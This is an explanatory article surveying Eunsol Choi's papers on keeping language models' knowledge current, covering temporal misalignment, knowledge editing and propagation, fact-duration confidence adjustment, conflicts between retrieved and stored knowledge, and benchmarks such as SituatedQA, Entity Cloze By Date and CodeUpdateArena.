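# Eunsol Choi's research on keeping language models' knowledge up to date

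## Why a model's knowledge goes out of date, and what Choi's papers set out to do

Eunsol Choi teaches computer science and data science as an assistant professor at New York University. She works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Since 2021, Choi and various co-authors have written a series of papers on how to keep language models' knowledge up to date. A language model learns facts from text collected up to a certain date, but people keep using the model long after that date, when some of those facts have changed.

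Researchers in this field often use the office of British prime minister as an example. To explain why models need corrections, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, described a hypothetical model from 2019 that still ranked Theresa May above Boris Johnson. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, used "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK" as their sample new fact. That example is now out of date too, because Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer on 20 July 2026, becoming the seventh prime minister since 2016, as Lawless (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*. Without other information, a model whose training text ends in 2025 will most likely still answer "Keir Starmer" when asked who the prime minister is.

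### One changed fact, three responses

"Keir Starmer" is part of the model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can state from its trained weights without reading a document. *Temporal misalignment* is the gap between the period that the training data describes and the time of the question. This gap makes an answer wrong only if the relevant fact has changed. The same model's answer about the capital of France is as good in 2026 as it was in 2025, but nothing in the weights marks which facts have changed.

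Whoever runs the model can respond in three ways. One is *retrieval*, in which a search component finds a news report about Burnham when a question is asked, and the model reads the report before answering. A simpler version is *prepending*, in which someone puts the new fact ("Andy Burnham is the prime minister of the UK") in the prompt before the question. Prepending skips the search, so researchers mostly use it as a comparison for other methods. It shows roughly how well a model can use a fact in its prompt, and a weight update should do about as well.

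Another response is to distrust the stored answer, which a system can do without any news about Burnham. There have been seven prime ministers in about ten years, so any old answer about who holds the office is doubtful. A system that can estimate how likely an answer is to be out of date can lower its confidence, decline to answer, or search.

The remaining response is *knowledge editing*, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it learns a particular new or corrected fact. The *injected fact* is the statement that the update should add, in this case the sentence about Burnham. Getting the model to repeat this sentence is easier than getting *propagation*, the ability to answer questions whose answers follow from the injected fact but are not stated in it. Liu and colleagues paired their Starmer sentence with two such questions: what year was the prime minister born (1962),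 and which party does the prime minister belong to (Labour)? To answer them, the updated model has to combine the new fact with what it already knew about Starmer. Burnham also belongs to Labour but was born in 1970, so the answer about the birth year changes and the one about the party does not. A model that had not been updated would still get the party right, so only the birth-year question can show whether a Burnham update propagated.

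An update can also change the answers to unrelated questions. *Specificity*, which many papers call locality, is the degree to which an update avoids this. Mitchell and colleagues test it by asking which team Messi plays for. Answers to questions closer to the edited fact are probably harder to preserve. For example, after the Burnham edit, the model should still name Starmer as the winner of the 2024 general election.

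Each of the three responses has drawbacks. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, argued that retrieval and editing are both incomplete because somebody has to know which facts have changed and keep supplying the new ones. Distrusting the model's answer avoids that dependence, but it cannot produce the name Burnham. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, found prepending very effective but did not consider it a solution, because the longer prompt requires extra computation on every question and the approach scales badly as new facts accumulate.

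Avoiding that repeated work is the main argument for weight updates, but recent evidence weakens it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared weight-editing methods with a simple retrieval baseline, and retrieval did better in every condition they tested. The edits also consistently damaged the models' core abilities. For someone who only needs a model to name the right prime minister, retrieval is the better starting point. Most of Choi's later papers on the subject address the still-open question of whether a model can absorb a fact properly, so that no one has to supply it again each time.

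### What Choi set out to do, and with whom

Choi has stated the motivation briefly in two talk abstracts. In *Adapting Language Models to a Dynamic World*, Choi (2023) observed that language systems increasingly rely on the memorized knowledge of large models, and that this knowledge tends to go out of date. Choi reported that most existing ways of updating the weights produce little propagation, while prepending the same information to the model's input works robustly. "Given this challenge", Choi turned to predicting which facts change quickly and adjusting the model's confidence to match. Choi thus presented distrusting old answers as partly a response to the weakness of weight updates. Someone maintaining a model would take the two steps in the opposite order, because it makes sense to find out what is stale before trying to replace it. The talk ended with question-answering systems that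 keep learning from their users' feedback.

A year later the emphasis had shifted somewhat towards retrieval. In the talk *Knowledge-Rich Language Systems in a Dynamic World*, Choi (2024) described two sources of knowledge, the model's parameters and the documents it retrieves, and judged the field "far from building systems that can reliably provide information" from them. The first half presented a tool that summarizes retrieved documents before the model reads them, and the second half covered outdated facts.

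The program described here is an interpretation of eight joint papers, and calling it planned would overstate the case. Choi lists "Continual Learning and Knowledge Editing" as one of four interests, alongside long-form question answering, interaction between people and language models, and spoken language processing. Choi's 2025 papers include one on text-to-speech datasets and another on finding the highlights of podcasts. Other people led most of the work on the eight papers. Going by the author order on dblp's bibliography page, *Eunsol Choi*, the first authors are Michael J.Q. Zhang, Yasumasa Onoe, Hung-Ting Chen, Shankar Padmanabhan and Zeyu Leo Liu. Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin is a senior co-author on five of the eight. Choi taught there before moving to New York, according to NYU's *Eunsol Choi* profile.

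In order of appearance:

- Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them.
- *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), led by Onoe, indexed new entities by the year they came into being, so that a tester can tell which ones a model cannot have seen.
- Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, examined what models do when their parametric knowledge and the retrieved passages disagree.
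- Onoe and colleagues, in May 2023, trained definitions of new entities into models and tested whether the models could draw inferences from them.
- Zhang and Choi, also in May 2023, predicted how long a fact will stay true, so that a system can discount the ones that have probably expired.
- *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), led by Padmanabhan, trained a model without a definition in its prompt to predict as it does with the definition there.
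- *CodeUpdateArena* (2024), led by Liu, carried the test over to programming functions whose interfaces have changed.
- Liu and colleagues, in 2025, trained a second network to reshape a weight update so that the updated model can answer the follow-on questions.

Later papers reused the earlier datasets for testing. Zhang and Choi scored their 2023 duration predictions on questions from *SituatedQA*, and Onoe and colleagues used *Entity Cloze By Date* to test propagation.

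### How the editing literature defines and scores an edit

Knowledge editing already had its own methods and tests when Choi's group took it up. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) defined the task in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They treat the model as a function f with weights θ. A revision is a triple (x, y, a), where x is a question, y is the model's current answer, and a is the desired answer. The editor must find new weights θ′ such that f(x; θ′) gives a, while every other prediction stays the same. Since it is impossible to check every other prediction, the researchers check a finite sample.

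Fine-tuning can fail the requirement to leave other predictions unchanged. In the question-answering experiment by De Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning all of the model's layers on the new answer succeeded every time, but it preserved only about 68% of the other answers sampled. Their editor succeeded about 95% of the time and preserved almost 99% of the other answers.

Ren and colleagues sort the methods that followed into four families:

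- Locate-then-edit methods find the weights that appear to hold a fact and rewrite them, as the ROME method of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, does in a single middle layer.
- Meta-learning methods train an editor on many sample edits until it can predict a suitable weight change, usually with a hypernetwork, meaning a second network that produces or alters the weight changes of the first.
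- Additional-parameter methods store the new knowledge in extra weights, such as adapter layers, and leave the original weights alone.
- External-memory methods keep the updates outside the model and fetch the relevant one for each question; *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), for instance, trains a classifier to recognise which questions an edit covers and a separate model to answer them.

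External memory doesn't change the model's weights, so it is knowledge editing only in a loose sense and is closer to retrieval. Of the two updating methods from Choi's group, PropMEND is a form of meta-learning because it extends MEND, the hypernetwork method of Mitchell and colleagues. The other, a distillation method from 2023, is a kind of fine-tuning and does not fit neatly into any of the four families.

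The usual scores have different names in different papers, but they cover much the same ground. With the Burnham sentence as the injected fact, they look like this:

| Question after the edit | De Cao and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? (recall) | success rate | reliability | reliability |
| Who is the UK PM? (paraphrase) | equivalence accuracy | generality | generalization |
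| What team does Messi play for? (specificity) | retain accuracy | locality | locality |
| What year was the UK prime minister born? (propagation) | no score | no score | portability |

The row for propagation covers a gap that Onoe and colleagues pointed out in 2023. They wrote that earlier tests had largely checked whether the edit took hold and whether irrelevant sentences changed, not whether the model could reason with the new fact. *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, a survey by Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), has since listed this ability, called portability, among four key measures, but a year later Ren and colleagues still found that many studies overlook it.

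### zsRE: an older dataset with a second career

One of the most widely used editing benchmarks, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), began as a dataset that Choi helped create for another purpose. Relation extraction means filling a knowledge base with facts from text, and Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, recast it as answering questions. The relation "educated at", for example, becomes the template "Where did x graduate from?" A program that can answer this question from a sentence about Alan Turing has extracted the fact. A user can add a new kind of relation by writing a question for it. On relations that were absent from training, this method raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from virtually zero to 41%.

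Crowd workers wrote the templates. Each worker saw four sentences with the entity masked and the answer underlined, and wrote a question that fitted all four. Other workers then tested the questions on new sentences. This produced 1,192 good templates covering 120 relations, at a cost of about $1,250. Combining the templates with sentences from Wikipedia yielded more than 30 million examples.

Although none of this concerns updating a model, a by-product attracted De Cao and colleagues four years later. Each question had several human wordings, which gave them paraphrases to test with. They removed the sentence so that the model had to answer from its weights, and they picked the new target answers from the model's own lower-ranked guesses. Because a target need not be true, let alone recent, their version tests whether an edit takes effect but is a poor imitation of the world changing.

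Other researchers kept using zsRE. Meng and colleagues tested on 10,000 records, each with a statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact, corresponding to the scores for recall, paraphrase and specificity. zsRE is also used to train editors. Liu and colleagues compared PropMEND with a standard version of MEND trained on zsRE. In February 2026, *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tested a new method on both zsRE and CodeUpdateArena, and in March *MetaKE* (2026) still described zsRE as widely used.

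zsRE barely separates editing methods on recall. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the specialised editors ROME and MEND (the latter trained on zsRE) scored 99.8% and 99.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6%. The paraphrased questions are harder, but they have the same answers as the originals, so a model can pass without connecting Burnham to a birth year or to anything else it has stored about him.

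## Deciding whether a stored answer still holds

Correcting a model's outdated answers requires first identifying them. Zhang and Choi began working on this problem in 2021 with SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place.

### Questions whose answers change

Zhang and Choi took questions from four public datasets, mainly NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries. Crowd workers marked whether each question's answer depends on the date with "yes", "maybe" or "no", and a question counted as time-dependent if at least two workers said yes. For each time-dependent NQ-Open question, workers used a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia to write a short timeline with the current answer, the previous answer and the dates when each started and stopped being true.

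Zhang and Choi turned each timeline into triples of a question, a date and the answer that was right on that date. For example, the answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" is 9 on 13 September 2017 and 10 on 18 September 2019. Some triples use the day an answer became true, to imitate people asking about recent news. Others use a random date from the period when the answer was true. The dataset also includes questions whose answers don't change, paired with arbitrary dates, because real users ask both kinds of question.

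About 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depend on when or where they are asked. The time-dependent ones are fairly easy to spot. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, labelled 93.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 94.0% for human annotators. However, the classifier only identifies answers that can change, so a maintainer still needs to find out which ones have changed.

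Answering the questions was much harder. Zhang and Choi tested DPR, a retrieval system trained on NQ-Open's 2018 answers. They replaced its 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021 and asked for current answers. DPR got 26.6% right where the answer had stayed the same since 2018, but only 11.5% where it had changed. With the old Wikipedia, it had scored 7.2% on the changed answers, so the newer text helped only a little.

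Zhang and Choi argue that new documents don't update the system that reads them. DPR's weights still reflected the questions and answers of 2018. Fine-tuning it on newer answers raised its accuracy on the changed questions to 17.2%, while accuracy on the stable ones barely changed, at 28.1%. An 11-point gap remains, so outdated training probably isn't the only cause. Questions with changing answers may also be harder.

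Stating the date in the question didn't solve the problem either. DPR's overall accuracy on the dated triples stayed at about 19% when a phrase such as "as of 2017" was added, and fine-tuning on such questions raised it to 23.0%. Zhang and Choi themselves scored only 57% on a sample, partly because many questions are ambiguous and answers had to match exactly.

Someone with two versions of the same text can look for changes directly. *DIFFQG* (Cole, Jain and colleagues, including Zhang and Choi, 2023) pairs Wikipedia passages with their versions from a year later and includes 759 questions whose answers changed or first appeared in the later version. It also includes 1,153 examples with no relevant change. The paper's best system detected the changes with an F1 score of 80.9%.

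### When the sources disagree

Updating a document collection rarely removes every outdated statement. One retrieved page may name Burnham as prime minister while another still names Starmer, and the model's parametric knowledge may favour Starmer too. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*, whether it is between parametric knowledge and retrieved text or among the retrieved texts.

Chen and colleagues created such conflicts artificially. They mainly tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that combines up to 100 retrieved passages to write an answer. They kept the questions it already answered correctly, then replaced the answer in the passages with a random one of the same type. For example, a passage saying that the 1995 Buffalo Bills won their division was changed to say that the 1936 Bills did. If the system still answers "1995" after every passage has changed, the answer must come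 from its weights.

The system rarely fell back on the answer stored in its weights. With all the passages changed, it gave the original answer for 2.4% of the NQ-Open questions and the substitute for 64.5%. In an earlier study, a model given a single passage had returned the original answer 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues linked the difference to the quality of retrieval during training. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer about half the time, whereas a set of 100 contained it 89% of the time. When the passages usually contain the answer, training does little to teach a model to rely on its weights.

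Parametric knowledge had more influence when the passages disagreed. After Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages containing it, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They concluded that the system was using parametric knowledge to choose between the two answers. Random substitutes probably exaggerate this effect, since the bias towards the original answer shrank when the alternatives were more realistic.

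The system also relied on very few passages. When the researchers changed all but the three passages that received the most attention inside the model, it still gave the original answer 69% of the time. It was also insensitive to wording. The researchers edited the passages to say that the 1995 Bills "did not win" and made similar edits for other questions. When the edits covered every relevant sentence, the system still gave the original answer 71% of the time.

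A system's confidence is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. About 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence, for example, should be correct. Conflicting evidence makes errors more likely, so it should lower confidence. But when Chen and colleagues changed a quarter of the relevant passages, confidence in the correct answer fell on only 48% of the NQ-Open questions. When they changed all of them, it fell on 52%. Both figures are about what random changes in confidence would produce. Confidence fell more often on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the figures were 62% and 74%.

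As a fix, Chen and colleagues proposed training a *calibrator*, a small separate model that uses the system's internal representations of the question, passage and answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. If the estimate is low, the system abstains. They trained the calibrator on pairs of examples, one with intact passages, where the system should answer, and one with conflicting passages, where it should abstain.

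The calibrator worked well on conflicts like those in its training data but transferred poorly to others. After training on random substitutions, it was right on 98.6% of conflicts of that type. It was right on only 28.6% of conflicts made by mixing passages from the 2018 and 2021 Wikipedias, which are much closer to what a maintainer would face. Training on such mixtures raised this to 92.9%, but the test had only 55 pairs. A calibrator trained on every type of conflict averaged 72.5% across four test sets, compared with 32.0% when the system's own confidence was used instead.

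### Discounting an answer by its age

A conflict can expose an old answer only if the system has newer text to compare it with. Zhang and Choi's 2023 method works without newer text by estimating the *fact duration*, which is how long a fact can be expected to stay true, and comparing it with the model's age.

The predictor is another BERT model. A program turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", and adds "lasting" followed by two blanks. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so its internal representation of them should contain some information about the likely duration. A small network converts this representation into probabilities for 13 durations, from seconds to centuries.

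Zhang and Choi trained their predictors without hand-labelled durations, using a dataset built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted an answer's duration as the time between its start and the start of the next answer. They also tried training on news sentences that mention a duration, such as a report of a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract, but the Wikidata facts worked much better. The trained predictors came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the time-dependent facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guesses the average.

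The next step is to adjust the confidence. Let c be the system's original confidence in answer a to question q, and let m be the time between the model's training date and the question. The adjusted confidence is

c_m = c × Σ_{d ≥ m} P(d | q, a)

The sum is the predicted probability that the fact lasts at least as long as m. A cruder version predicts a single duration, leaves the confidence unchanged until m reaches that duration, then sets it to zero.

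As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024 and someone asks in December 2026 who the British prime minister is. The model answers "Keir Starmer" with confidence 0.90. If the predictor gives a 70% chance that such a fact lasts at least two years, the adjusted confidence is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it gives a 25% chance that the fact lasts at least five years, the adjusted confidence for the same answer in December 2029 is 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.23. An answer about the capital of France would keep almost all its confidence in both years.

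This example also shows a failure. Starmer left office in July 2026, well before a five-year parliament would have ended, so a system that answers whenever its confidence is above 0.5 would give the wrong name. Even a perfect duration estimate wouldn't have helped, because the rule counts from the model's training date and not from the date when the fact became true. Starmer was prime minister for slightly more than two years, which satisfies the rule, but he had already served five months of that time when the training text ended.

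Zhang and Choi acknowledge both problems, early changes and missing start dates. In one error, the question was when Iceland's last volcanic eruption happened. The 2018 answer was 2010, and the system predicted that it would last ten years, so a three-year-old model's answer seemed safe to use. Counting from 2010 would have put the expiry in 2020, before a new eruption in March 2021. The system also makes the opposite mistake, predicting that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would change after a year, although the series had ended.

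In their main test, Zhang and Choi scored systems trained on 2018 answers against the answers from 2021, which were different for 157 of the 322 SituatedQA questions. The accuracy of T5, a model that answers from its weights alone, dropped from 36.0% to 17.4%. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a perfect score is zero.

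| Confidence adjustment | Calibration error, T5 | Calibration error, DPR with 2018 Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same total reduction, spread evenly over all answers | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Fact-duration rule | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence for every answer known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The rule cut the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, compared with the 50–60% reported in the paper's introduction. Much of this gain comes from lowering confidence for all answers, since an even reduction achieves about 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), stayed at about 0.77 for T5 and rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 for DPR. The rule is therefore good at correcting overconfidence in an ageing model, but considerably weaker at identifying which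 answers to distrust.

The predictor was still useful for deciding when to search. Zhang and Choi let T5 answer from its weights unless the predictor gave at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed, in which case DPR searched the 2021 Wikipedia. This got 20.5% of the questions right while searching for 45.7% of them, compared with 19.6% right when searching every time. When they prompted GPT-4 with its knowledge cutoff and the current date, it declined to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers hadn't changed.

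### How newer models do

These studies appeared between 2021 and 2023, and most of the models they tested were very small by current standards. Somewhat newer models still have difficulty estimating how quickly an answer changes. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) assembled 4,031 questions, some from SituatedQA, and sorted them into 12 classes from "within an hour" to "never". Without examples to follow, open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters picked the exact class 29–40% of the time and came within one class 60–76% of the time. The labels are imperfect, since another language model produced them and human annotators agreed with 76% of a sample.

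Piryani and colleagues also marked 1,121 questions whose answers change faster at some times than at others. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and then stay the same for years. The 2023 predictor takes only the statement as input, so its prediction can't change with the date.

Web search has made a much bigger difference. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search. With its own web search, it got 93.5%, excluding questions it declined to answer. Luna and six open-weight configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4% when given the same saved search results. The questions differ from those in SituatedQA, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the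 2021 finding that fresh documents barely help clearly no longer holds for simple facts.

Many of the remaining errors occur when a model doesn't open any of the pages it finds. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. With the saved search results, answers based only on the short previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Models may skip reading in the harder cases, which could contribute to this difference, but a direct test supports the idea that not reading the pages causes errors. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

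A model can give an outdated answer even with the page in its prompt. Walters and colleagues examined the intermediate layers of Qwen3-8B as it answered questions about footballers' clubs. When it failed, the new club ranked ahead of the old one in some intermediate layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. Models can also show knowledge of a new fact in one format and not in another. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), models tested on the 2025 benchmark evolveQA often chose the current answer in a multiple-choice test but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves.

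Conflicting sources remain a larger problem. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it. These scores understate how models do on ordinary questions, because many of the questions come from *SealQA* (2025), whose creators revised the hardest ones until leading models consistently failed. The two best systems went wrong mainly because they were misled by other pages after finding the evidence, rather than because they failed to find it.

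Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents to test which kinds of pages lower its accuracy. It scored 70.8% with only the correct evidence and 64.6% when they added outdated pages. The score was 55.6% when they added a mixture of outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question (about the United States, say, when the question is about the whole world). It fell to 43.1% when they also included fabricated pages and old news under new dates. Having a model first filter the documents for relevance and reliability raised this to 57.6%, so models have some ability to judge documents that they don't use when answering directly.

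Frequent changes cause errors even when every source is reliable. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAKS, a benchmark that gives models a novel or a synthetic story piece by piece and repeats the same questions after each piece. The correct answer to a question changed 4.7 times on average. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.5% on the novels and 66.3% on the synthetic stories. Across all the models, average accuracy on the novels was 65.4% when answers changed rarely and 53.0% when they changed often. Without extended reasoning, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 tended to switch answers when nothing had changed, while Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 tended to keep old answers after the correct one had changed.

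Outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by only about six points when it also had the correct page. An outdated document on its own is much more harmful. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took questions that models answered correctly without retrieval and added one document that had since been superseded. With neutral wording, this overturned 37% of the correct medical answers from a Qwen model and 30% from a Llama model. Telling the models to follow the document raised the figures to 75% and 66%, although some of that is just the models following the instruction. In a separate stress test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

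Ahmed and colleagues then kept the old document fixed and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. Changing the date alone had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Fact-duration estimates might therefore be more useful if a system attached an expected expiry date to each document it retrieves. The benefit would probably be smaller than in this experiment, because estimated dates would be less reliable than the verified ones used here.

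## Testing whether a model has learned a new fact

Asking a model for an injected fact is a weak test of whether it has learned that fact. Training on "Andy Burnham is the prime minister of the UK" directly raises the probability of those words in that order, so the model can pass by repeating them.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured how much better models can be at repeating a fact than at using it. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on facts from a biomedical database, such as that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled about 99% of such facts. But when a question required combining two of the training facts (which drug targets the proteins that embryos express?), the models answered only 8–18% correctly.

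Choi and co-authors built three tests that ask for more than repetition.

### Predicting words about new entities

*Entity Cloze By Date* tests what a model can predict about entities newer than its training data. It contains about 35,000 sentences from the Wikipedia articles of 2,106 entities, such as Hurricane Ida and the Apple Card, each with a year of origin between 2017 and 2021. Every sentence mentions the entity and has a few words masked shortly after the mention. One item, dated 2020, reads "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram ___", and the missing words are "DNA inside the cell".

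The score is *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected the correct words are to the model. If the missing text has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the i-th one probability p_i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

Lower perplexity is better. In an invented example, the model gives three missing tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time.

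The researchers compared each model's perplexity with and without a definition of the entity (the first sentence of its Wikipedia article) in the prompt. As a control, they also tried the definition of a randomly chosen other entity. These are the results for entities from 2020 and 2021:

| Model | Nothing added | Another entity's definition | The entity's own definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
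| T5 | 19.43 | 17.34 | 13.60 |
| BART | 28.79 | 33.74 | 22.00 |
| GPT-Neo | 33.36 | 45.92 | 22.33 |

T5's perplexity fell by 5.83 with the right definition and by 2.09 with an irrelevant one, so more than a third of the apparent gain may not come from learning about the entity. The researchers suggested that the additional text might change how T5 encodes word positions, or that the text sometimes contains something useful to T5. The remaining 3.74 is a better estimate of how much the definition's content helped. With BART and GPT-Neo, the irrelevant definition made predictions worse, so comparing the right definition with an empty prompt probably understates the value of its content.

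Perplexity can also improve a lot without the model getting many more answers right. For entities from 2020, the correct words were among T5's top ten predictions 20.8% of the time without a definition and 24.8% of the time with one. Some of the missing words are impossible to work out from a definition, such as the date on which a newspaper first used "Megxit" in a headline. The years of origin, which come from the Wikidata database, don't guarantee that an entity is new to the model. Scientists had been working on mRNA vaccines for decades before 2020, so T5's training data may well have mentioned them.

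### Drawing a simple inference

In their 2023 study, Onoe and colleagues used part of this dataset to test weight updates. They also wrote an easier test, Entity Inferences, with 170 multiple-choice items about 85 television shows, natural disasters and invented people. In one item, the definition describes *Dracula* as a "drama horror television serial", and the model must complete "Dracula makes me feel ___". The right answer is "scared", and the other options include "athletic" and "brave". The option the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

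The researchers updated a model on one definition at a time, then tested it on questions about that entity and, to measure specificity, on questions about similar entities. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with the editing methods MEND and ROME, and with prepending the definition:

| Model and method | Entity Inferences, accuracy | Similar entities, accuracy | Entity Cloze By Date, perplexity |
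| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo, no update | 34.1% | 34.1% | 38.8 |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuning | 57.7% | 18.3% | 36.8 |
| GPT-Neo, MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% | 48.6 |
| GPT-Neo, prepending | 60.0% | 34.1% | 22.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, no update | 32.9% | 32.9% | 42.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 62.9% | 24.1% | 39.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 54.3% | 29.9% | not reported |
| GPT-2 XL, prepending | 64.1% | 32.9% | 26.6 |

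On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning was almost as accurate as prepending the definition, but it nearly halved GPT-Neo's accuracy on similar entities. One possible reason is that a model trained on the *Dracula* definition starts to treat other shows as frightening too. MEND did little damage to accuracy on similar entities, but it taught the model little. ROME's results fell between those of fine-tuning and MEND.

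On the harder Wikipedia sentences, none of the updates lowered perplexity nearly as much as prepending did. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity by 2.0, compared with 16.3 for prepending, and MEND raised it. ROME's perplexities were above 100. Onoe and colleagues left ROME's results out of their main results because ROME takes a subject, a relation and an object as input, and most definitions don't fit that form.

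They argue that word overlap explains much of the difference between the two tests, because updates helped mainly when the definition already contained the answer. To check this, they collected 152 Wikipedia items where it did, such as one where the missing word is "Arizona" and the definition says the wildfire was in Arizona. On these items, fine-tuning lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1, and MEND to 12.6. The definition contains the answer in only 29 of the 1,000 items in the main Wikipedia test, compared with 92 of the 170 in Entity Inferences. A model can therefore do fairly well on Entity Inferences by copying words from the definition.

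Overlap probably isn't the whole explanation. It also helps prepending, which lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity on the "Arizona" type of item to 3.2. Onoe and colleagues found that more partial overlap between the definition and the test sentence went with larger gains on Entity Inferences, but they found almost no such relationship on the Wikipedia sentences. They concluded that the Wikipedia sentences may also require harder kinds of inference.

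Entity Inferences scores are also easy to misread without a baseline. With about ten options per item, random guessing would get about 10% right, but the models got 33–43% before any update because a name like "Dracula" is already a strong clue to the answer.

### Using a changed function in a program

Code allows a stricter test because a computer can run the model's answer. For *CodeUpdateArena*, GPT-4 generated 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages and wrote 670 programming problems that require the changed functions. Because the changes are invented, no model could have learned about them in training before the benchmark went online.

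One change adds an option to `math.pow(x, y)`, which calculates x to the power of y. Setting `inverse=True` makes it return 1/x^y instead. In the accompanying problem, a property investor wants to calculate the present value of future income with the formula 1/(1+r)^n. The reference solution is `math.pow(1.0 + r, n, inverse=True)`.

A model that hasn't learned the new option could still solve this problem with ordinary division. A program therefore counts as a success only if it passes all the tests with the new version of the function installed and fails at least one with the old version. Before any update, GPT-4 solved 54.1% of the problems on a single attempt, but only 2.7% in a way that used the change.

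Even this rule gave wrong results at first, because many of the tests called the new function to work out the expected answer. Those tests crashed when the old version was installed, so programs that ignored the change appeared to depend on it. With those tests, GPT-4 scored 22.7% without an update. The researchers fixed this by writing the expected answers into the tests as plain values.

These are the corrected success rates on a single attempt:

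| Model | No update | Documentation prepended | Fine-tuned on documentation | Fine-tuned on solved problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | not tested | not tested |
| CodeLlama | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

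Fine-tuning on the documentation brought essentially no improvement. Prepending it to the prompt helped the two stronger models a lot, but CodeLlama gained only about two percentage points. Matching the gain from prepending is therefore a low bar for a model that can't make much use of documentation in its prompt.

Fine-tuning on solved problems worked better than prepending the documentation for all three smaller models. The training set included two solved problems for the change being tested and two for a different change. This is easier than learning from documentation, because the solutions show the model how to use the function. Some of the gain came from getting used to this type of problem. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 scored 9.6% after training only on problems for other changes, not far below the 12.4% it scored with the right documentation in its prompt. Including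 problems for the right change raised the score to 34.8%, so the model also learned something specific to that change.

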